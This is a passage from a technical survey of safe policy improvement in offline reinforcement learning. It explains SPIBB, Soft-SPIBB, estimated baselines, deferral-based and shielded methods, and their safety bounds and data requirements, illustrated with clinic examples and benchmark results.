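(A baseline with these probabilities would normally produce about 25 records of the third action in 253 visits, but the example uses three to keep the numbers small.) The third action is rare in the data, so it keeps its baseline probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.9 goes to the second action because its estimated value is 6, compared with 4 for the first. This raises the state's estimated value from 0.6 · 4 + 0.3 · 6 + 0.1 · 9 = 5.1 to 0.9 · 6 + 0.1 · 9 = 6.3. Plain optimisation would always take the third action and predict a value of 9 from only three records.

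The gain of 1.2 does not depend on the third action's value. Both policies take that action with probability 0.1, so if its true value is 4 instead of 9, both totals fall by 0.5 and the difference stays the same. Comparing the policies within one model makes this cancellation possible, but it is exact only inside a single state, because the two policies may reach that state at different rates.

Step 5 is necessary because a change in one state affects the choice in earlier ones. Suppose an action in an earlier state always leads to this state and gives no immediate reward. With γ = 0.95, that action is worth 4.8 before the update and 6.0 after it. If the alternative in the earlier state is worth 5.5, the update makes this action the better choice.

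### A variant that may avoid rare actions

Now let the third action have an estimated value of 1. SPIBB still takes it with probability 0.1, because step 4 leaves the probabilities of rare actions unchanged. The estimated value of the state rises from 4.3 to 5.5.

Laroche and colleagues call the original method Π_b-SPIBB and also propose a variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, that treats the baseline's probability as an upper limit for a rare action. The variant goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest, gives each rare action its baseline probability, and stops at the first well-observed action, which receives the remaining probability. Here the second action has the highest estimated value and receives all the probability, so the policy is (0, 1, 0) and the estimated value is 6. When the third action's value was 9, it came first and kept its 0.1, so the variant and the original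 gave the same policy.

In the clinic with fifty rare treatments, only the usual treatment has enough records. The original SPIBB therefore returns the baseline unchanged, and the success rate stays at about 58%. The variant drops every rare treatment with at most one success in its three records. On average, this removes 39 of the fifty and raises the success rate to about 59.5%, close to the 60% the clinic would reach by giving everyone the usual treatment.

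### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the original algorithm's policy π loses at most ζ against the baseline in the true model, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log(2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)].

V_max is a known upper limit on the size of any return. The logarithm belongs inside the square root, as Weissman's inequality requires. The 2019 paper's appendix and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* put it there, but the 2019 paper's main text prints it outside. Apart from an extra factor of 2 in the logarithm, the square root is the L1 radius of a pair with N∧ records.

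The term in square brackets is the improvement that M̂ predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is in the class that SPIBB searches. The analyst chooses N∧ and δ, runs the algorithm and only then learns ζ. If the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real gain. Lowering N∧ gives the algorithm more freedom and so increases the predicted improvement, but it also increases the first term.

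### Why the bound tolerates rare pairs

The bound can depend on N∧ even when some pairs have three records or none, because SPIBB copies the baseline on those pairs and doesn't need a separate estimate for each. Suppose the main clinic has referred 200 patients to a specialist unit that uses forty treatments, with five patients on each. Five patients are too few to estimate one treatment's cure rate precisely, but the unit's overall cure rate is based on all 200 and has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB leaves the unit's mix of treatments unchanged, so it needs only the overall rate to decide whether to refer more patients.

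The proof generalises this by treating a well-observed action, together with everything that happens until the next well-observed action, as a single long action, known in reinforcement learning as an option.

1. An option starts with a well-observed action. In each state after that, the baseline's probabilities determine whether a rare action comes next, and if so which one. As soon as it is the turn of a well-observed action, the option ends and the policy makes a new choice.
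2. Every policy that SPIBB may return copies the baseline on rare pairs, so it differs from the baseline only in how it chooses among options.
3. The baseline produced the data, so each record of a well-observed action is also a sample of the option that starts with it. Every option therefore has at least N∧ samples, and Weissman's inequality limits the L1 error in where it ends. Call this limit ε. It is the square root in the theorem.
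4. Errors of at most ε in the options change a policy's return by at most 2εV_max / (1 − γ). The new policy's true return may be lower than estimated by that much, and the baseline's true return may be higher by as much. The true improvement is therefore at least the predicted one minus 4εV_max / (1 − γ).

Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of 2 in step 4 is unnecessary, but they have not proved it. Step 3 has a small gap. Weissman's inequality applies to how often each option ended in each state in the data, whereas ρ(π, M̂) uses outcomes computed from M̂ and the baseline's exact probabilities. If the baseline prescribes a treatment with probability 10% but by chance 7% of the recorded patients received it, the two calculations weight that treatment differently. The proof switches from one to the other without comment. The difference is probably minor, but a complete proof would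 have to bound it.

The option argument explains why SPIBB avoids the failure of the 2016 approximation with fifty specialist units, where the algorithm referred every patient to a unit that had achieved good results by chance with three patients. The doctors at the main clinic never made such referrals, so the data contain no records of them, and SPIBB treats the referral action as rare and keeps its baseline probability of zero. If the doctors had referred at least N∧ patients to a unit, at least that many would have received its established treatment, and its estimated cure rate would no longer be based on only three patients.

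For a fixed V_max, the error term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the usual measure of the planning horizon. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with importance sampling, whose data requirement can grow exponentially with the horizon. If rewards arrive at every step, V_max also grows with the horizon, so the error term grows with the square of the horizon, still far slower than exponentially.

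In a model with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, a threshold of N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.1 make the error term about 126 even if no return can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) note in *More for Less* that the counts the theory requires are often too large for practical use, so people treat N∧ as a setting to tune.

### Why the variant has no such theorem

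The variant changes the mix of rare actions based on only a few results for each, so the recorded outcomes no longer reliably predict how the new policy will perform. Suppose half of the unit's 200 patients received a standard treatment and the other half were split among twenty rare treatments, five patients each. Every treatment has a true cure rate of 50%. The variant keeps the rare treatments that cured at least three of their five patients and moves the other patients to the standard treatment. About half of the rare treatments are kept, and their average recorded cure rate is 69%. The unit's cure rate under the new policy, as estimated with M̂, is therefore about 55%, although the true rate is still 50%.

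The main clinic might then send patients to the unit even though their present treatment cures 52% of them. The original SPIBB could make the same mistake through ordinary sampling error, but only the variant systematically overestimates the unit's performance, because it keeps the rare treatments that happened to do well in the data. The variant's probability limits still prevent it from going as far as giving every patient one treatment that did well by chance.

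### The gridworld experiment

Laroche and colleagues first tested both versions on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 75%, to each side with probability 10%, and backwards with probability 5%. The baseline is a randomised policy with a return of 0.4, and the best possible return is 0.6.

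They used data sets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, with 100,000 runs at each size, and report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1% of runs, known as the 1% conditional value at risk (1% CVaR). With δ = 0.05, the safety guarantee allows an algorithm to miss its target by any amount in 5,000 of the 100,000 runs. The 1% CVaR therefore tests more than the guarantee covers, because it averages the worst 1,000 runs.

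The rivals were plain optimisation of M̂, the 2015 importance-sampling method, the policy with the best worst-case return (robust MDP) and the reward-adjusted MDP.

| Method | Mean over all runs | Mean over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation | Above the baseline but well short of the optimum | Very poor, at times even with large data sets |
| Importance sampling | Cautious with little data, slightly better than plain optimisation with more | Nearly safe |
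| Robust MDP | Worse than plain optimisation | Too low to appear on the graph |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | One of the two best | Below the baseline on small data sets |
| SPIBB, original | Close behind the two best | Slightly behind the variant |
| SPIBB, variant | One of the two best | Above the baseline throughout |

The original SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and the smallest data sets (ten trajectories). At a threshold of 20, both versions were more cautious with little data and still came close to the optimum with a lot of data.

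More data did not steadily improve plain optimisation. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to actions that the baseline takes very rarely, which may have only one or two records even in a large data set. State-action pairs with no records do less harm because the experimenters started their values at the lowest possible level; starting them at the highest gave awful results. As the data set grows, some pairs gain enough records to be harmless while others go from none to one or two, so the optimiser keeps finding new actions that look good only by chance.

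The table shows the robust and reward-adjusted policies without their acceptance tests, which the policies always failed. With the tests, both methods would have matched the baseline in every run, which is safe but no improvement. The poor worst-case figures therefore do not contradict the 2016 safety proofs.

Another test used data generated by a uniformly random policy, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline on rare pairs. The theorem does not cover this case, because the actions that follow a recorded action no longer come from the baseline. At a threshold of 20, both versions still clearly outperformed competing methods on the worst 1%, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. Plain optimisation became safe at 100 trajectories, because no action was systematically scarce in the data.

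This experiment also suggests why the variant does well despite lacking a proof. With random data, the original did slightly better. Laroche and colleagues explain that a competent baseline tends to take better-than-average actions. When such a baseline produces the data, an action with few records is usually a poor one, and the variant gains by avoiding it. When the data are random, having few records no longer suggests that an action is poor.

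### Random MDPs

To see whether the results depended on the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated a new MDP for each run. Each had 50 states according to the main text, or 25 according to the appendix, with four actions per state and four possible next states per action. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal state, which they chose to be hard to reach. The best policy took about ten steps to get there.

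They also varied the quality of the baseline, from 10% to 90% of the way between a uniformly random policy and the best one. The weakest baseline was easy to improve on. Plain optimisation and the reward-adjusted MDP had the best mean performance and safety there, while SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data. With the strongest baseline and a threshold of 10, the SPIBB variant had the best mean performance, followed by the reward-adjusted MDP, the original SPIBB and plain optimisation. On the worst 1% of runs, only the two SPIBB versions were safe by the paper's standard.

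That standard is somewhat loose. Scores are normalised so that the baseline is 0 and the optimum is 1, but Laroche and colleagues call −0.5 a good performance with the strongest baseline. That baseline is already 90% of the way to the optimum, so −0.5 means a fall to 85%. They add that the theory predicts such a loss because it guarantees improvement only up to ζ. But at a threshold of 10, the theorem's ζ is large enough to allow any loss.

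The way they built the baselines also favours the variant. They started from the true value of each action, gave better actions higher probabilities, and then shifted some probability at random until performance fell to the target. A low baseline probability is therefore evidence of a bad action. Similarly, a treatment that doctors rarely use may be a bad one, but it can also be rare because it is new or expensive.

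Two later studies changed the benchmark. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, added a second, easier goal after constructing the baseline. Their method lets the policy change a little even on uncertain pairs. With the strongest baseline, plain optimisation and the reward-adjusted MDP now had the best means but were unsafe, while the SPIBB methods remained safe. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, ran a similar test 10,000 times, and the two SPIBB versions had about the lowest means of all the methods. On the worst 1% of runs, they did very well with little data, and the variant again beat the original. The new goal probably explains the drop in their means, because the baseline was not designed to reach it and a policy has to depart further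 from the baseline to benefit.

Scholl and colleagues also tested a method that helps to isolate the effect of copying the baseline. Like SPIBB, it uses a count threshold, but it assigns rare actions the lowest possible value instead of their baseline probabilities. It did very badly with little data. When nearly every action is below the threshold, nearly all have the same low value and the method has no basis for choosing among them, whereas SPIBB follows the baseline.

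The second benchmark, Wet Chicken, puts a boat on a river above a waterfall. The reward grows as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over starts again upstream. The baseline, written by hand without using the true transition probabilities, heads for the middle of the river and takes a random action 10% of the time. Here the SPIBB methods did well on the mean too, where only the reward-adjusted MDP beat them. The methods that restrict the policy again did best on the worst 1%. These results are better evidence for practical use than those on the random MDPs, because the baseline did not draw on the optimal solution.

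### How the experimenters chose the settings

Laroche and colleagues tested different settings for each competing algorithm in the true environment and reported the best compromise they found. An analyst with only a fixed batch of data can't test settings this way.

The SPIBB experiments used the version of importance sampling based on Student's t-test, because the exact bound was too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. They set δ to 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%. The method was nearly safe in the gridworld at this setting, but that is an observed result with almost no guarantee. At δ = 1 the mean was higher, but the method was strongly unsafe on small data sets. At the usual δ of 0.05 it would have rejected more candidates and improved less.

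The robust MDP's results hardly changed with its confidence setting, but the reward-adjusted MDP worked only with penalty coefficients in a narrow range around 0.003. On random MDPs, Nadjahi and colleagues found that from 0.0035 upwards the policy stopped trying to reach the goal, whereas Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 on nearly the same benchmark and got one of the best mean results. The two implementations probably differ in some way that the papers do not describe, so an analyst who took the coefficient from one paper and the code from the other could get a useless policy.

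The search therefore helped the rivals' performance but voided their guarantees. For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues similarly tried thresholds from 5 to 100, and Scholl and colleagues used a grid search to choose 10 for the random MDPs and 7 for Wet Chicken. SPIBB's theorem guarantees nothing at such values either, so the benchmarks compare how well the methods work as heuristics, not how safe they are proven to be.

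SPIBB's main advantage in these tests is that its threshold is easier to set than the penalty in the reward-adjusted MDP. Raising the threshold predictably makes the policy more conservative, and if it is too high, SPIBB returns the baseline. Too large a penalty can produce a policy worse than the baseline. An analyst who can't test a policy before deployment can therefore choose a high threshold and risk only missing an improvement.

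## Relaxing the assumptions of bootstrapping, 2019 to 2026

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats an action with 19 records as unknown and one with 20 as known. It also needs the baseline's exact action probabilities, and it copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, which makes sense only if the baseline is acceptable there. Later methods loosen these conditions, but they usually weaken the guarantee or require other knowledge.

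### A budget in place of the threshold

Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, may change the probability of any action, but a change uses up more of the budget when the action has few records. In every state the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and e(s, a) is a margin of error. One suitable margin is

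e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log(2|S||A| / δ) ).

This bounds the error in an action's estimated value under the baseline, as a fraction of the largest possible return. It has no 2^|S| term because it concerns a single average rather than a whole distribution. The original SPIBB is the special case where rare actions have an infinite margin and all others have a margin of ε/2. Two policies differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, so well-observed actions can never exceed the budget.

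The state in the SPIBB example has three actions, with 200, 50 and 3 records and estimated values of 4, 6 and 9. Using 1/√N as a simple margin gives 0.07, 0.14 and 0.58. The table shows the best policy for each budget.

| Policy | 200 records | 50 records | 3 records | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
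| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 6.8 |
| SPIBB, threshold 20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 6.3 |

With the small budget, the policy can't move all the probability off the worst action. The larger budget also lets it risk some probability on the action with three records. If that action is really worth 4, the resulting policy's value is about 5.5, compared with 5.8 for SPIBB and 4.6 for the baseline.

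Linear programming solves this problem exactly. Nadjahi and colleagues also give a faster approximation, which repeatedly moves probability from the lowest-valued action to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error, until the budget is used up. On random MDPs with the strongest baseline, the approximation beat both versions of SPIBB on the mean and on the worst 1% of runs. On the worst 0.1%, it fell slightly below the baseline, but only when the strongest baseline was combined with fewer than 20 trajectories.

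### Where the safety proof fails

The budget leads to a short safety argument. A policy's true gain over the baseline is a sum over the states it visits, with later visits discounted. Each state contributes

Σ_a Q_b(s, a) · [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)],

where Q_b(s, a) is the true value of taking action a and following the baseline afterwards. Replacing Q_b with an estimate changes this sum by at most εV_max, because the budget limits exactly this weighted error. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the estimated contribution is never negative, the policy therefore loses at most εV_max/(1 − γ). Nadjahi and colleagues call such a policy advantageous.

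Soft-SPIBB does not guarantee that its policies are advantageous. After the first round of policy iteration, it evaluates actions by what follows under the current policy rather than the baseline. In an earlier example, one action was worth 4.8 if the baseline continued and 6.0 once a later decision had improved, while the alternative was worth 5.5. Soft-SPIBB will move probability from the alternative to the first action, which is a loss by the baseline's values.

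To cover such policies, Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem, which assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a trajectory. The expected margin at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the present one, with κ below 1/γ. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple models. Suppose a treatment has two equally likely outcomes that lead to separate states, and each state offers one action. If 100 patients received it, about 50 reached each state, so the margin there is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. At γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of less than about 1.05. Two outcomes violate it for any γ above 0.707, and more outcomes violate it for smaller values of γ.

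Scholl and colleagues also checked the random MDPs on which Soft-SPIBB had done well. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair. Their counterexample shows that the proof can't support the claim of safety, but it doesn't show Soft-SPIBB doing harm, because it has only one possible policy.

### The corrected algorithm and its cost

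Scholl and colleagues returned to the shorter argument and changed the algorithm to meet the condition that argument requires. At each update, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB also requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the baseline's estimated action values.

They also had to change the estimate, because the original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from M̂, which are not averages of independent observations as the inequality requires. The corrected method averages the returns that followed each state-action pair in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy loses at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible size of an observed return. The bound still requires the returns for each pair to be independent, which is not strictly true when one long trajectory passes through the same state many times.

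The new constraint rules out some real improvements, such as the move to the action worth 4.8 in the example above, but it did little harm in the benchmarks. The corrected algorithm performed slightly worse than Soft-SPIBB on random MDPs. On Wet Chicken, the boat problem, Scholl and colleagues ranked it slightly ahead of Soft-SPIBB in the worst 1% of runs.

But those tests used budgets tuned for performance. On random MDPs the tuned value was ε = 2. At that value the theorem permits a loss of 40, although no return exceeds 1. To get a useful bound on Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues reduced the budget from 1 to 0.01. The baseline scored 29.5, and the theorem guaranteed 21.5, barely above the 20.7 of a uniformly random policy. The mean of the worst 1% of runs was only 30.4 with 100,000 steps of data and 32.1 with a million, compared with an optimum of 43.1.

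A margin that accounts for the variance of the returns raised the million-step result to 35.4 with the same guarantee. Halving the budget again improved the guarantee to 25.5 but lowered the million-step result to 33.2. All the bounds held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests they are too loose.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a variant with no proof, performed best in the SPIBB family on both benchmarks. Only increases in an action's probability count against its budget, so the policy can stop taking a poorly observed action without using any of the budget. The SPIBB variant that treats the baseline's probabilities as upper limits also lets the policy drop such actions.

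### Estimating the baseline

Doctors can't usually state the probability with which they prescribe each drug. The natural substitute is the observed share,

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

with equal probabilities in states that have no records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* gives a bound for this case. If an algorithm is safe up to ζ when it knows the baseline, then with the estimate it is safe up to

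ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N ),

and the probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. N is the number of trajectories and not of individual records, because the visits within one trajectory depend on each other. No setting of the algorithm reduces the extra term. If one did, an analyst with no data could pretend that an excellent policy had produced the empty data set and claim to have improved on it.

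The extra term is large. With 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and δ′ = 0.05, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 49 million trajectories.

The proof splits the possible loss into two parts: the new policy's shortfall against the estimated baseline π̂_b, and π̂_b's shortfall against the true baseline π_b. For the first part, it applies the original guarantee as though π̂_b had generated the data, on the grounds that π̂_b makes the data more likely than π_b does. But the original guarantee assumes a baseline fixed before the data are collected, and π̂_b is computed from the data. The step is plausible, but a full proof would need to account for this dependence.

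On random MDPs, over 250,000 runs per setting, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly higher mean performance with the estimated baseline than with the true one. The paper's explanation is that the estimate is better than the baseline in some states and worse in others, and the algorithm can steer towards states where the estimate is better. Another likely reason is that π̂_b gives zero probability to actions that never appear in the data, which are mostly bad in this benchmark. In the worst runs on small data sets, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did about as badly as the estimate itself, which performed well below the true baseline.

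The losses were larger in a simulated helicopter task, where the state is a continuous position and velocity, so exact counts don't exist. The paper estimated the baseline with a neural network and, separately, from the actions recorded in nearby states. The true baseline scores 2.27. The table gives the mean score over 1,000 data sets and, in brackets, the share of runs that beat the baseline.

| Method | Source of the baseline | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
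|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 2.85 (93%) | 3.34 (99%) |
| SPIBB | Neural network | 2.29 (58%) | 2.97 (97%) |
| SPIBB | Nearby records | 2.23 (51%) | 2.75 (93%) |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 2.99 (99%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural network | 2.48 (76%) | 3.30 (over 99%) |
| Soft-SPIBB | Nearby records | 2.66 (79%) | 3.45 (98%) |

With 10,000 transitions, the loss from estimating the baseline was tolerable. With 3,000, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did worse than the true baseline in more than 40% of runs, which is too often to call it a safe improvement. But the alternatives that need no baseline did far worse on the small data sets. The reward-adjusted method, for example, beat the baseline in 0.6% of runs.

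### Deferring to the people who made the decisions

Software needs an estimate of the baseline only if it has to imitate the doctors. If the doctors are still at the clinic, the policy can leave the uncertain cases to them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* turns this idea into an algorithm called Decision Points RL.

1. In each state, the algorithm keeps an action only if it has at least N∧ records and its average recorded return is at least the average for the state as a whole.
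2. States with at least one such action become decision points. In all other states the policy returns the instruction "defer".
3. From the data, the algorithm estimates where each kept action leads by the time the patient reaches the next decision point, how long this takes and what reward accumulates on the way.
4. Policy iteration on this smaller model selects one action for each decision point.

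The algorithm therefore plans directly with the long actions that SPIBB uses only in its safety proof. It never needs the probabilities of the doctors' choices between decision points, because the recorded outcomes already reflect those choices.

Decision Points RL has an advantage over SPIBB in the clinic with fifty rare treatments, where SPIBB returned the baseline. It compares the usual treatment's recorded success rate, about 60%, with the average over all 2,000 patients, about 58%. Both rates are estimated from plenty of data, so it prescribes the usual treatment for everybody. It doesn't have to identify which rare treatments are bad, because only their combined effect on the average matters.

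With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy loses no more than

(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (1 / N∧) · log(C / δ) ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. The size of the model enters only through C. For the 25-state grid with a threshold of 20, where SPIBB's error term was about 126, this bound is at most 12. That is a large reduction, but it still guarantees nothing when returns can't exceed 1. The restriction to actions that look good under the baseline also has the same drawback as in the corrected Soft-SPIBB: the policy never takes an action that pays off only after a later decision has improved.

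The paper criticises SPIBB for its dependence on a known baseline. It tests this on a 10 × 10 grid with data from a "careless" expert, who acts optimally except in a few states, where the expert picks the worst action 90% of the time. When SPIBB was run with an estimate of this behaviour, its worst runs got worse, and Decision Points RL did better. This is consistent with the random-MDP results, in which estimating the baseline also hurt the worst runs but not the mean. The comparison favours deferral, though, because a policy that defers can hand the decision to the real expert, while SPIBB has only an estimate of the expert's behaviour.

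The paper also applied the method to hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The method required 50 similar records before recommending an action, and deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, not from treating patients, but such estimates should be more reliable for a policy that rarely departs from the data. A doctor could also review the short list of changes before adopting any of them. When nobody is available to take over, as in an automatic controller, deferral again requires a copy of the baseline.

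### Hidden states, changing conditions and several objectives

A clinic often sees test results but not the patient's true condition. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) handle this case by assuming that the baseline chooses actions from the latest observation and a memory with finitely many settings. Each combination of observation and memory setting then serves as a state. SPIBB runs as before, using counts of how often each action followed each combination. The guarantee depends on the memory retaining everything relevant from the past.

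If bacteria become more resistant every year, old records become misleading, and a high count no longer means a good estimate. Chandak and colleagues (2020) use importance sampling to estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, then fit a trend to these estimates to forecast the candidate's future performance. They use a confidence interval around the forecast to decide whether the candidate replaces the baseline. The method uses neither counts nor an L1 set, but it assumes that conditions change smoothly, so it offers no protection against a sudden new strain.

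When a single reward combines several objectives, a policy can score higher overall while doing worse on one of them, for example by curing more patients but causing more side effects. Satija and colleagues (2021) give each objective its own reward and require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on every objective. Their version of SPIBB keeps the count threshold and adds a constraint for each objective. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci, 2022) starts from a set of formal requirements and replaces the counts with high-confidence off-policy evaluation, the approach used in the 2015 tests.

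### Blocking actions that may be dangerous

All these methods treat the baseline as an acceptable fallback. If the doctors sometimes prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs, SPIBB's policy will keep recommending it wherever records are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield, a filter that removes actions whose worst-case risk is too high. The analyst has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions, and the data are used only to estimate the transition probabilities.

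1. Build an interval MDP from the data. Hoeffding's inequality gives each possible transition a margin of √(log(2/δ_T) / 2N(s, a)), where δ_T is the allowed failure probability δ divided by the number of transitions in the model.
2. State the requirement: reach a target state without entering an unsafe state first.
3. Compute, for every state and action, the highest probability of meeting the requirement that the agent can secure against the worst transition probabilities in the intervals. Block the action unless this probability exceeds 1 − θ.

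Suppose a model has 20 possible transitions, with δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2. A treatment caused a dangerous reaction in 4 of 200 patients (2%), and the others recovered. The margin is 12 percentage points, so the worst-case risk is about 14% and the treatment stays available. Another treatment caused a reaction in 1 of 50 patients (also 2%), but its margin is 24 points, so the shield blocks it.

To combine the shield with SPIBB, the paper removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then copies this shielded baseline on rare state-action pairs and never chooses a blocked action.

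With probability at least 1 − δ, the shield guarantees that every allowed action leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of meeting the requirement, provided the agent takes the safest actions from then on. This doesn't limit the policy's total risk. Suppose that at each of ten visits the clinic can choose between a harmless treatment and one with a 10% risk of a dangerous reaction. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky treatment every time, because the harmless one remains available later. A policy that always picks the risky treatment causes a reaction in 65% of patients.

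The proof also has a gap in its first step. Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies, but the paper centres its intervals on a Bayesian estimate. In Frozen Lake, one of its benchmarks, using this estimate amounts to adding four imaginary records of every possible outcome. With little data, the centre can lie far from the observed frequency.

The guarantee of improvement changes too, because the new policy is now compared with the shielded baseline. If the shield removes good actions, the new policy may be worse than the original baseline. SPIBB's theorem also does not directly cover the shielded baseline, because the original baseline produced the data.

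The paper tested shielded SPIBB on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs for each setting and δ = 0.1.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Count threshold | θ | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | Falling into one of five traps |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | Going over the waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | Falling into a hole in the ice |
| Pacman | 117,649 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | Meeting one of two ghosts |

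(For the random MDPs, the main text gives 100 states and the tables give 50.)

With small data sets, the shield generally improved both the mean and the worst 1% of runs, and with large ones the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally. The effect was greatest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every data size. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies almost never scored below zero, which would indicate some chance of falling into a hole. But with little data, they avoided the holes without reaching the goal. On random MDPs, the shielded policies started slightly below zero because many actions there risk ending in a trap. A shielded version of DUIPI, a method that lowers an action's value according to its estimated variance, showed similar gains.

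The formal guarantee probably explains little of the improvement on small data sets. It assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the threshold. In Frozen Lake, an action that could lead straight into a hole needs about 120 records to pass, even if no record shows a fall. In Pacman, an action that could lead straight to a ghost needs around 80,000. Where no action passes, the paper allows the safest one and any others within a small margin of it. The shield then ranks actions cautiously, but without a guarantee. This would also be consistent with an odd result in some benchmarks, where the shielded baseline became worse as the data grew. More data narrow the intervals, so more actions pass the fixed threshold, including risky ones.

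The shielded methods also had more information than the unshielded ones. In three of the benchmarks, the requirement is to reach the goal without meeting a hazard, which is almost exactly what the reward measures. The shield is given the goal, the hazards and the possible transitions, so it can do part of the planning before SPIBB starts. A comparison with an unshielded method that had the same information would show how much of the gain comes from blocking dangerous actions.

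## How much data the guarantee needs, and how the bound was reduced

The thresholds of 3 and 7 in the shielding experiments are far below anything that SPIBB's safety theorem supports. The theorem gives the possible loss ζ for a chosen threshold N∧, but a clinic would rather choose the tolerated loss and ask how many records it needs. Wienhöft and colleagues rearrange the formula to answer that question:

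N∧ = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ).

V is the largest possible size of a return. The rearranged formula leaves out the improvement that M̂ predicts, because nobody knows it before running the algorithm.

### Tens of millions of records per action

With V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and four actions, the factor in front of the logarithm is 32 / (0.01 · 0.0025) = 1.28 million. For 25 states the logarithm is 24.9, so SPIBB needs about 32 million observations of a state-action pair before it may depart from the baseline there. For 100 states the logarithm is 78.3, and SPIBB needs about 100 million.

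Plain optimisation of M̂ doesn't fall back on the baseline where records are short. Laroche and colleagues take the corresponding condition for it from the 2016 work on robust baseline regret, and it has an 8 in place of the 32. That comes to 8 million observations for 25 states, but every state-action pair needs that many, including those with treatments that doctors almost never prescribe. In all of their experiments, the least-observed pair had so few records that the bound on its L1 error was 2, the largest value the error can take.

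SPIBB needs less data when the predicted improvement is large. If M̂ predicts a gain of 0.1, the theorem's error term can be 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a quarter of the records is enough. In the 25-state gridworld, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so the gain can't be much above 0.2. Even with a gain of that size, the theorem requires about 3.5 million observations per state-action pair.

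Better inequalities for the L1 distance can shrink the logarithm, but most of the requirement comes from the factor of 1.28 million. Even if the logarithm fell to log(1/δ) = 2.3, the threshold would be 2.9 million. Halving ζ quadruples the threshold, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls the required counts "prohibitively large", which is why practitioners tune N∧ instead. With 50 states, four actions and a threshold of 3, the theorem's error term is about 428 times V, although no policy can lose more than 2V. In the gridworld, the most that can be lost is the baseline's return of 0.4, so the theorem needs about two million observations per state-action pair before it rules out some of the possible losses (again ignoring any predicted gain).

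Below that level, the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing useful. Its confidence setting also stops mattering, because once the analyst has fixed N∧, changing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 changes the reported ζ but not the policy. The method is then a sensible rule that has done well in simulations, but it doesn't give a clinic a probability that its new policy will fail.

### Splitting a transition into yes-or-no steps

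Wienhöft and colleagues split each transition into a chain of steps with two outcomes each. This removes the 2^|S| term, which makes up most of the logarithm in large models.

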